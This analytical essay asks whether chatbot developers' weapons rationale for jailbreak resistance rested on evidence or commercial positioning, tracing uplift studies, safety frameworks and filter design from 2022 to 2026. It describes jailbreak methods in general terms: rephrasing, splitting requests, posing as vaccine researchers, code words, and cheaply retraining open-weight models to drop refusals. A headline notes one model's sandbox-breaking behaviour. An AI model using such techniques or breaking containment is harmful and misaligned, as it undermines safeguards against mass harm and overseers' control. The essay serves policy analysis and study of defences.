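# Did the Weapons Rationale for Jailbreak Resistance Rest on Evidence or on Positioning?

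## The weapons rationale, the dispute over it, and what would count as evidence

Jailbreak robustness is how reliably an AI chatbot and its filters refuse help that the developer has decided to withhold, even when a user works hard to get it. From 2023 onward, chatbot companies increasingly justified their work on it by citing the risk of weapons. They said a chatbot that anyone could talk out of its refusals might help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon or mount a serious cyberattack. Critics answered that the companies had picked this reason because it served their interests. Defenders replied that the warnings were about what the technology would soon be able to do, and that nobody should wait for a disaster before taking precautions.

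### Refusals, jailbreaks and filters

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The text includes material on chemistry, virology and computer security, so the model learns some of that material. The developer then trains the model further to be useful and to decline certain requests. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the training shifts the model towards answers that score well. Refusal training, the part that teaches the model to decline, changes how it responds to a request but mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so a differently worded request can still bring that knowledge out.

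A jailbreak is an input or conversation that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Many need no technical skill. A user can rephrase the request, split it into innocent-looking steps, or claim to need the answer for legitimate research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with guidance from more than 30 countries and international bodies, mentions one crowd-sourcing effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. As developers train their models against known attacks, attackers keep finding new ones.

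Since training alone doesn't stop every jailbreak, developers add further layers. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts these by where they act. Some screen or rewrite what the user types, some intervene while the model is generating its answer, and some check the answer before the user sees it. Most such filters are classifiers, models that estimate whether text contains something harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the ones built by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Its earlier filters judged the question and the answer separately. Attackers got past them by scattering a harmful request across harmless text, or by having the model answer in code words. The newer design judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. One classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a second classifier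 that uses more compute. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real traffic. The researchers concede that no defence is perfectly robust.

All these layers run on the developer's servers. Anyone can copy and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so someone who downloads one can leave out the filters and train away the refusals.

### The four premises

Developers have several reasons to want their models hard to jailbreak. A jailbroken chatbot can write scam emails, harass people or embarrass the company. The weapons rationale is the stronger claim that jailbreak robustness matters *mainly* because it keeps people from getting help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks. Cunningham and colleagues give a version of it in their introduction, calling jailbreak defences "critical for mitigating high-risk threats", particularly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear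 (CBRN) weapons.

For the rationale to hold, four things have to be true.

1. Models give, or soon will give, real uplift towards mass harm.
2. People who want to cause such harm would use the models for it.
3. Jailbreak robustness would deny those people the help.
4. No unguarded substitute gives the same help.

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with the best tools otherwise available, usually the internet. It is easily confused with capability, but a model may explain a dangerous procedure perfectly and still give no uplift, because the same explanation is on a public website or because understanding was never the obstacle. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, therefore want every study to specify in advance who the users are, what they have without the model,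 which weapons and stages count, and how large an improvement matters. Their own trial shows why this is needed, since the model met their bar for expert-level instruction in all four CBRN domains but materially improved non-experts' attack plans only in the radiological one.

A better plan also leaves an attacker far from having a weapon. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain from a malicious intention through an idea and a genetic sequence to a live agent, which the attacker must then grow, test and release. Information helps mostly near the start. Later steps require equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. One of the main aims of the laboratory trials was to measure whether a chatbot can supply some of that skill.

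Testing a model cannot settle whether malicious people would use it. Company disclosures are the main source of evidence on that question. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked several accounts that had used its models in ways that "could support" the development of biological weapons. *AI fears hasten calls for regulation* (Gonzalez, 2026) makes the stronger claim that threat actors had used the models to try to develop bioweapons. The weaker wording would also cover a careless but legitimate researcher, whereas the stronger wording asserts intent, which is hard to judge without the conversations.

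The weapons rationale depends mostly on people with intermediate skill, because a highly trained microbiologist may not need a chatbot and a complete beginner may fail even with a good one. Bengio and colleagues report an ongoing debate about whether AI mainly speeds up experts or enables novices.

Tests of denial should count the people a filter stops, but most count the prompts it blocks. If a filter blocks 99% of attempts to get some answer and the attempts are independent, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In practice, the chance can be lower because a developer can ban an account after a few suspicious tries, or higher because attackers can learn from failures. Either way, a high block rate per prompt doesn't directly measure how many plots the filter prevents.

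If one chatbot refuses a request, the person can turn to another company's product or to an open-weight model. The quality of those alternatives has changed from year to year, so whether the premise about substitutes is true could change from one model release to the next.

### Marginal risk, with numbers

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what already exists without it. The idea predates the dispute about jailbreaks, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned it into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. The analyst names a specific threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the model adds risk, asks how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions. They applied this procedure to seven published analyses of misuse and found six incomplete. They said this did not make the six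 wrong, but meant that the studies did not demonstrate added risk on their own.

A simple formula covers most of what the argument needs:

$$\text{added harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{rise in success probability} \times \text{harm per success}$$

$$\text{harm prevented} = \text{added harm} \times \text{share of attempts that safeguards stop}$$

"Stop" has to mean that the person doesn't get the help from any source. In an example with invented numbers, ten people a year attempt an attack, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. An unguarded chatbot raises each person's chance of success by half a percentage point, from 0.1% without AI to 0.6%. The added harm is 10 × 0.005 × 10,000, or 500 expected deaths a year. If safeguards stop 80% of these people from getting help, they prevent 400 of those deaths.

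Now suppose an equally capable open-weight model is free to download, and 95% of the people whom the chatbot turns away switch to it. The filters work exactly as well as before, but the share of attempts they really stop falls from 80% to 4%, and the deaths prevented fall from 400 to 20. If the open-weight model gives only half the uplift, things look quite different. The people who switch still lose half of the help, and the safeguards prevent about 210 deaths. So whether a substitute exists matters less than how far it lags behind. (An analyst can instead put the open-weight model into the baseline, in which case the rise in success probability shrinks. Doing both counts the same substitute twice.)

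The choice of baseline explains much of the disagreement in this field. A chatbot may add a lot to what someone could find in a library, but very little to what they could get from last year's open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against treating a closed model as the safe reference point, since its safeguards may fail.

The invented example also shows why five years without a successful attack would be only mild evidence against the danger. Ten attempts a year, each with a 0.6% chance of success, would produce one successful attack roughly every 17 years. The chance of seeing none in five years would be about 74% with the dangerous chatbot available and about 95% without it.

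*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) offers a serious version of this calculation for one narrow scenario, an epidemic started by an individual or tiny group. The model multiplies the number of people in various educational groups by the share who could make a virus, the share who would avoid being caught, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the resulting deaths. Righetti then assumed that AI would enable another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help with workable attack plans. In the model, this raised the yearly probability of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%, adding roughly 12,000 expected deaths a year if nobody takes countermeasures.

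This estimate is useful mainly for its structure. Its 90% ranges are so wide (0.02% to 1.4% without such AI, 0.15% to 13% with it) that the top of the first range is above the central estimate for the second. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower central estimates, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. Righetti assumed a certain amount of uplift and calculated what would follow, so his estimate can't show that any AI model provides that uplift. He did improve on the simple formula by letting AI raise the share of graduates who try as well as the share who succeed, since people may attempt something once it looks feasible.

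### Three claims that need different evidence

"AI could help someone build a bioweapon" can mean at least three things: that models were already dangerous when the developer gave the warning, that they were on course to become dangerous, or that precaution was justified because nobody knew. People on both sides switch between these meanings, usually without noticing.

To support a claim that current models are dangerous, researchers need trials of those models that compare people who had the model with people who had only the internet, on tasks that resemble the hard parts of making a weapon. An alarming transcript isn't enough, because it lacks that comparison. Peppin and colleagues asked for both a sound account of how AI would lead to harm and a robust test of that account, and concluded in late 2024 that the evidence then available did not support the popular fears. Their conclusion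 counts heavily against claims that the models of 2023 or 2024 were already dangerous, but much less against claims about 2026, and they explicitly left open the question of future models.

A small trial can easily miss a modest effect and produce a null result, meaning no statistically significant difference. A modest effect on a catastrophic outcome may still matter. But a null result doesn't support the warning, and a developer who cites "we could not detect uplift" as a reason for alarm should explain the reasoning.

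The claim about trajectory needs a forecast that could fail, with a specified capability, threshold and date. Righetti's ten percentage points are such a threshold, because a sufficiently large trial could show whether a model had crossed it. A forecast that models will be dangerous "soon", with no date, can never turn out wrong. Rising scores on biology tests support the claim only to the extent that they track what people can do in a laboratory. If models did become dangerous in 2026, that would support those who predicted it in 2023, but it wouldn't mean that the 2023 models were dangerous.

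Precaution requires a probability that isn't negligible, a large enough harm, and a safeguard less burdensome than the harm it can be expected to prevent. It doesn't require a positive trial or a confirmed forecast. The argument took this form in 2025, when, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the wider problem that governments may lock in useless measures if they act early and may leave people exposed if they wait.

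In the invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the chatbot gives the assumed uplift, and that it otherwise gives none. With no substitute available, the safeguards still prevent 40 expected deaths a year. The harm done by a filter that blocks a tiny fraction of conversations looks small by comparison, though many of the people blocked may be virologists. A licensing law that keeps small companies out of the market does far more harm, so it needs better evidence. The same evidence can therefore justify the filter but not the law, and much of the dispute over regulation comes from treating the two as one package.

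The weakness of the precautionary argument is that "we could not rule it out" is true of nearly everything. A developer who makes the argument seriously should be able to say which result would lead it to relax the safeguards. It also helps to rate the size of a danger separately from the strength of the evidence for it, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does for each kind of risk.

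### The accusation of positioning

Positioning means giving a reason because doing so benefits the speaker, whether or not the reason is true. The accusation comes in three versions, and Garance Burke of the Associated Press touched on all of them in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). She was discussing the companies' warnings about dangerous AI in general, not only those about weapons.

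*Regulatory advantage.* Companies may warn of catastrophe so that lawmakers write rules that suit them. At the extreme this is regulatory capture, in which a firm or industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example through testing requirements that small rivals can't afford. Experts told Burke that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, seemed to want to set their own safety rules. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, went further and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over safety (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

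The hype argument is that saying a model might help build a weapon advertises its power, because people will assume it can also handle a company's accounts. Burke pointed to the money that both companies and their investors stood to make from expected stock market listings.

Talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm in the present. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told Burke that Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than surveillance, the environmental impact of data centres or the use of AI in war.

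In response, Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

Critics often present these versions together, but they imply different behaviour. A firm that wants to burden its rivals can be expected to support binding rules and lobby over the details, while one that only wants to sound impressive doesn't need rules and may well oppose those that legislators propose. A lobbying record that supports one version can therefore weaken another. If the aim is distraction, the firm's budgets should show safety staff and money moving away from present harms.

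Another complaint, often made alongside these, does not depend on anyone's motives. The virologist Rasmussen (2026) wrote in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* that people in biosecurity usually turn to "scenarios" when they have no evidence for their claims. Her criticism covered more than jailbreaks. If she is right, the warnings lack support even if everyone who gave them was sincere.

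### What a motive can and cannot show

Proof that Anthropic or OpenAI gained from the weapons rationale would not show whether any of the four premises is true, just as a drug company's profits from a medicine don't show whether the medicine works. Uplift depends on the people and models involved, regardless of who benefits from claiming it.

Motive does matter when the listener has only the speaker's word to go on. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and then its developer says that it is. If the developer would say so 90% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, the outsider should raise the estimate to about 69%. If the developer profits from the warning and would give it 60% of the time even without any danger, the outsider should raise the estimate only to about 27%. The motive makes the warning weaker evidence,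 and a warning that the developer would give whether or not the danger was real is no evidence at all. But the warning would count as evidence against the danger only if the developer were more likely to give it when there was none, so critics can't conclude that the claim is false just because the developer profits from making it.

The discount also disappears once outsiders can check the claim. Peppin and colleagues, who are on the sceptical side, include several people who worked for Cohere or Mistral, companies that sell AI models and could gain from lighter regulation. That hardly affects the weight of their review, because anyone can read the studies it cites and check whether it describes them fairly. Much of the evidence on the other side is harder to check. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators publish their biological results in varying detail, or withhold them because the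 details are sensitive. This is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. But it also shields weak claims from scrutiny, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the missing details are dangerous or the claim is weak.

Some of the warnings come from people who are not promoting a product. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites a consensus statement in which scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum, warn that biological misuse requires less expertise as models improve. The statement is still testimony, and the scientists may be relying on the companies' own tests, but there is much less reason to discount it as commercially motivated.

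The weapons rationale could easily rest on both evidence and positioning. A company might hold several true beliefs about why its models should resist jailbreaks and put the most useful one in the press release. Its safety researchers and its lobbyists may also support the same rationale for different reasons. A commercial advantage therefore doesn't show that the company lacked evidence, and decent evidence doesn't show that the company spoke because of it. The most informative cases are those where evidence and positioning would lead the company to act differently, such as a trial that finds no uplift just before a launch, a worrying result that would delay a product, or a bill that would cost the company money to obey.

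## How developers' stated reasons for refusals changed, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 the harms chatbot developers wrote about were mostly things a model might say. By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were building their strictest jailbreak defences around biological and chemical weapons, and in 2026 Anthropic held back products because it thought its misuse filters weren't good enough. The companies' own documents show fairly closely when these changes happened, which helps in judging whether new results or political events prompted them.

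### Toxic language and bank robberies

In April 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had asked crowdworkers to try to get an early chatbot to help with a harmful goal, such as planning a bank robbery, or to use toxic language. They deliberately let the workers decide what counted as "harmful".

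Ganguli and colleagues, also at Anthropic, followed in August with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find out how it fails. They collected 38,961 attacks and had reviewers sort a sample by topic. Weapons were one of about twenty categories, and were much less common than discrimination and hate speech.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, its announcement warned that the model would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias. The post illustrated the progress so far with a request for ways to bully someone called John Doe, and it did not mention weapons.

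Harms such as racist answers need little proof, since anyone who reads one can see what is wrong with it. A claim about weapons is harder to support because it needs evidence of uplift. Developers who shifted to citing weapons as a reason for refusals mostly didn't provide that evidence for the first two years.

### Weapons move up the list

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with the *GPT-4 System Card*, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. It listed twelve areas of concern. The spread of conventional and unconventional weapons came fifth, behind invented facts, harmful content, unfair treatment of social groups and disinformation. Cybersecurity came seventh. The evidence on weapons was the opinion of outside experts who had tried the model. They thought GPT-4 alone wouldn't enable anyone to make a weapon, but could shorten the research by turning up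 public information that is hard to find.

Four months later Anthropic put biological risk first. *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (July 2023) described more than 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person misuse biology more than the internet alone could, that this effect was probably small so far, and that it could become serious within two or three years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given the US Senate much the same forecast the day before it was published.

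Gupta and colleagues complain that internal assessments at both companies relied on expert judgement, with no control group, random assignment or threshold fixed in advance. This is true of both documents. Experts can tell whether an answer is correct, so their opinion is fair evidence of what a model knows, but it is weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic at least presented its worry mainly as a forecast, so people who later quoted the post as proof that the chatbots of 2023 were dangerous claimed more than Anthropic had.

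### The safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework, meaning a policy that ties safeguards to the dangerous capabilities a model shows. Anthropic defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle germs, and put its existing models at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. The policy covered only catastrophic risks, so it set no levels for hate speech or bias.

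OpenAI released a test version of its *Preparedness Framework* that December. OpenAI graded each model from low to critical in cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and autonomy, and said it would release only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Of these categories, only persuasion resembled the older worry about what models say.

Google DeepMind named autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research as risk areas in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024, and said that models at the time could not cause the harms the framework addressed. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Because Meta released the parameters of its main models, it could not depend on filters in the same way, and it used the framework to decide whether to release a model at all.

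OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories when it revised its framework in April 2025, saying it would handle the problem through its usage rules and by investigating misuse. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list. So developers did not all narrow their lists to weapons, although every list included weapons and cyberattacks.

By 2026 the frameworks had much in common on CBRN. Gupta and colleagues, who include staff of Amazon, another developer with a framework, compared the published thresholds and found that they largely require the same things of an uplift study. The users must be non-experts, the model must give expert-level instruction that reliably gets them to a working weapon, and the improvement must be statistically significant and large enough to matter. None of the evidence that companies cited in 2023 came near this demanding standard.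 But the companies differ a lot in how they turn the standard into a test, which leaves each of them much freedom to decide when a model has crossed its threshold.

### From policy to filters

For more than a year the frameworks changed little about how chatbots treated their users. Then, in January 2025, Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers*, which described the first generation of the filters that Cunningham and colleagues later improved. The system targeted CBRN weapons, and a public contest to break it used questions about chemical weapons. In automated tests the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The system tied jailbreak robustness directly to the weapons rationale. It also required about 24% more computing for each answer, which would have been hard to justify if the aim had been only to make a chatbot polite.

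A few weeks later, in mid-February, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that the model they were about to release, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. The launch was days away, and competitors were rushing to release their own models. A private warning that could delay a launch is much better evidence of sincere belief than a press release. The evidence is still imperfect, because the public learned of the warning from a magazine profile for which Amodei posed for photographs.

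Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet at level 2 but said there was a substantial chance that its next model would need level 3. On 22 May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4 with the level 3 safeguards. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, as it had done for every model before Opus 4, and it called the decision precautionary and provisional. The new filters covered only CBRN weapons, and Anthropic said users should see refusals only on a very narrow set of topics.

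OpenAI gave nearly the same reason two months later. In June it had said it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level in biology. In July it applied that level's safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that could browse the web and operate a computer. It conceded that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These are the clearest statements of the weapons rationale on record, and both companies rested them on precaution, with no positive finding that the models were dangerous. Both decisions cost something in computing and in annoyed users. But "we cannot rule it out" depends heavily on how hard the company tried to, and outsiders had little access to the tests. (Gupta and colleagues point to a review that found no model report meeting a standard checklist for chemical and biological tests.)

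### One model, two levels of safeguard

In 2026 cyberattacks became the leading example. Anthropic at first limited its Mythos Preview model to a small group of organisations because of the model's hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company went from treating all existing safeguards as insufficient for such a model to selling a public version in under three months. Anthropic explained the change by saying it had become more confident in its safeguards, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026).

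That public version, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted for a small group of security defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), warned that people could misuse the model's abilities "in areas like cybersecurity" to cause serious damage. The company had tuned the filters conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests, though they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reported that the filters covered biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and distillation, which means training a rival model on the outputs of this one. Stopping distillation protects Anthropic's business, whether or not it also reduces the risk from weapons.

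The system's design matches the stated reason in two ways. When the filters catch a request, an older and weaker Claude model answers it, which makes sense if the danger lies in how much help the user gets. It would be an odd way to deal with offensive content, since a slur from a weaker model is just as offensive. Vetted organisations can also use the unfiltered version, which fits a worry about who is asking.

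The government intervened three days after the launch. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5, and the US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including its own non-citizen staff, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June. James (2026) writes in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* that testing had by then confirmed that weaker models could do the same thing, which means the jailbreak had added little or no risk. Anthropic still brought Fable back with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are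 Back with New Security Guardrails*.

Anthropic then loosened the filters. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) presented the next version, in September, as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Version 5.2, released on 9 November, reportedly had about 55% fewer blocks than 5.1 in early testing, with a fall of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing, penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and most biology research tasks.

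Anthropic says the safeguards in 5.2 are as robust as before. That could well be true, since a more accurate filter can block fewer people and still stop the same attacks, but the number of blocks can't show it. The loosening does show that customers' complaints affect what the safeguards block. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards make it possible to offer the model to everyone, and invites organisations in security or biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Both versions have the same list price, so if the split is meant to increase sales, it at least doesn't do so by charging more for the version with fewer restrictions.

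### Holding back releases

Three weeks later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had found the classifiers "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and that the pause had delayed some launches.

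News coverage partly merged the release pause with another decision from the same essay, to delay training the next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no specific incident prompted it. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, leads with the release pause, the only one of the two decisions that directly concerns jailbreak robustness.

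The pause is probably the strongest action any developer has taken on the weapons rationale, since it delayed product launches for a filter. But Amodei's reason is hard to check, because he gave no test score, named no model and didn't say what standard the classifiers had missed. The cost is also uncertain, because Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

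By then, loss of control had joined weapons as a stated concern. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) ranked losing control of AI systems first among the risks of AI, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism second, and economic disruption third. For misuse, he linked to Anthropic's threat-intelligence report of that month, which described malicious use the company had detected, a different kind of evidence from the expert opinions of 2023. The November essay, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons first and then loss of control, but several of its proposals, such as speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, have nothing to do with jailbreaks.

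A developer of open-weight models can't rely on filters, but it could leave cyberattack material out of the training data. A downloader can remove refusals more easily than restore knowledge the model never learned. If a company left this material out to limit misuse, that would count against the simplest version of the regulatory-advantage critique, since a company that gives its models away has little to gain from rules that would burden open-weight developers.

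### Whether results or politics set the dates

If developers changed their stated reasons because of new findings about their models, their statements should have come soon after those findings. Statements made for political reasons should cluster around hearings, summits and bills.

| Date | Statement | Results behind it | Nearest policy event |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 system card | Expert opinion on that model | None close |
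| July 2023 | Anthropic's red-teaming post | Months of expert testing | White House commitments, five days earlier |
| September and December 2023 | First Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks | No controlled trial yet | UK summit and US executive order, October and November |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's framework | Present models judged not capable | Seoul summit, four days later |
| February 2025 | Meta's framework | No single result prompted it | Paris summit, one week later |
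| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 safeguards | Tests of that model | House vote on state AI laws, same day |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent safeguards | Tests of that model | EU code of practice, one week earlier |
| June 2026 | Fable and Mythos split | Cyber tests of the Mythos models | Export order, three days later |

Companies published most of the frameworks around government summits. The British government asked companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at the Seoul summit sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris meeting. Meta published its framework a week before that deadline. Governments were therefore a large part of why these documents appeared when they did. Governments had also started naming specific harms. The White House commitments of July 2023, which seven companies signed, asked for testing on biological, chemical, radiological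 and cyber risks, and on bias.

OpenAI's experts had tested GPT-4 on weapons before its release in March 2023, and Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts took about six months, so both efforts began well before the White House announcement. The companies may still have taken up the subject to please governments, but they may also have told officials about the danger, leading officials to ask for policies on it. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

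Closeness in time is weak evidence, because AI policy events have been so frequent that one falls near almost any date. On the day Anthropic launched Opus 4, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That vote is not a plausible explanation for the safeguards. Anthropic had been preparing them for months and had said in February that it would probably need them.

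The 2025 decisions fit the first explanation better. Companies made them for particular models after testing those models, and followed rules they had written earlier. The 2026 shift in emphasis from biology to cyberattacks also came with a model that had unusual hacking ability. The statements of 2023 fit less well. When RAND and OpenAI published controlled trials in January 2024, neither found a statistically significant benefit from the model, yet no developer took biology out of its framework. Keeping it was reasonable if the claim was about future risk. But a company that only wanted the rationale for its political value would have done the same, so the episode does little to distinguish the two explanations.

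Politics plainly changed a safeguard in June 2026. Anthropic built the new Fable classifier after a government order and kept it even though tests had shown that weaker models could do what the jailbreak allowed. Its leaders were also asking for rules that week. The day after Fable's launch, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on Amodei's call for mandatory testing of risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. He almost certainly had the launch in mind when he chose the timing, but that does not show whether the proposals would have favoured Anthropic.

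### What stayed in the usage policies

Developers never stopped forbidding the older harms. OpenAI's usage policies of March 2023 banned weapons development in the same list as hateful content, malware, fraud and sexual material involving children. Its policies of October 2025 still covered harassment, self-harm and sexual violence, and listed weapons after them. In 2025 Anthropic revised its policy to name CBRN weapons explicitly, where the earlier version had covered weapons and dangerous materials in general. It relaxed some limits on political content at the same time but kept its bans on hate, harassment and child abuse.

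Newer companies also cover both kinds of harm. Reflection tested its first open-weight model, released in November 2026, for risks from biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has a separate chapter on child safety. Reflection advertises that the model refuses 88.9% of harmful requests, which is an average over all its categories of harm.

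Companies added weapons to their reasons for refusing and kept the older reasons. The justification for the most expensive defences and for federal law did change. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government take on the safety of the most advanced models, leaving states free to regulate other matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

There is a decent reason to worry much more about determined users seeking help with weapons than about those seeking offensive language. A user who tricks a chatbot into a racist joke mostly offends himself, and ordinary refusal training already protects people who would have come across the joke by accident. Getting help with a nerve agent endangers other people, and a user's effort to get it makes him more worrying. This argument doesn't cover everything on the older list, however. Fraud, harassment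 and sexual images of real people also have victims outside the conversation, and users who want to produce them have good reason to look for a jailbreak.

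## The biological evidence available when the rationale was adopted, 2023 to 2024

When Anthropic and OpenAI included biological risks in their first safety frameworks in late 2023, nobody had published an experiment comparing people using a chatbot with people using only the internet. The public evidence came from a classroom exercise, a hackathon and Anthropic's account of research it kept private. The first controlled results appeared in January 2024.

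### Two experiments without a control group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour experiment that several policy papers later cited. The researchers divided non-scientists on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) into three groups and asked them to get chatbots, including GPT-4, to help cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses, pointed to published laboratory methods and suggested how people without the skills might get help. The researchers concluded that language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

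No group used only a search engine, so the exercise can't show whether the chatbots gave any uplift. The researchers called it qualitative and not rigorous, and thought none of the four viruses especially likely to cause a pandemic. The Decoder's headline, *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, omits that caution, though nobody in the class had handled a virus.

The exercise was better evidence about refusals. Two groups got past refusals with jailbreaks they had found online, and politely claiming to be working on a vaccine was often enough. The third group posed as people worried about laboratory leaks and met no refusals.

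Later in 2023, an overlapping team tested what happens when a model's refusals are removed. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, one to three hours to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The participants were told to pretend that they wanted to kill people and to say so openly. They questioned two versions of Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The normal chatbot almost always refused. Outside developers had retrained the other version, which the team called "Spicy", to ignore its safety training for about $200, and it nearly always tried to answer.

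None of the 17 participants obtained everything they would have needed, though one came very close. The researchers could get all the key information out of the Spicy model in under an hour, but they already knew which questions to ask and which answers were wrong. Their result shows what experts could get the model to produce, but it doesn't show uplift, and again there was no comparison group with only the internet.

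The $200 is the most useful number in the paper because it shows how little protection an open-weight model's refusals offer against someone willing to pay for retraining. Gopal and colleagues wanted to show something broader, that releasing future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents. They accepted that openly releasing the models of the time arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but wrote that releasing future models would. The hackathon could not test that prediction, which depended on their expectation that models would keep improving.

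### Anthropic's unpublished research

Anthropic did not publish the questions, answers or scoring from the expert testing behind its warning of July 2023. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the experts had spent comparable time looking for the same information online, or what Anthropic meant by calling the present effect small. Some secrecy was reasonable, but the company could have described its comparison and the number of people involved without revealing how to make a weapon.

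### RAND's red-team study

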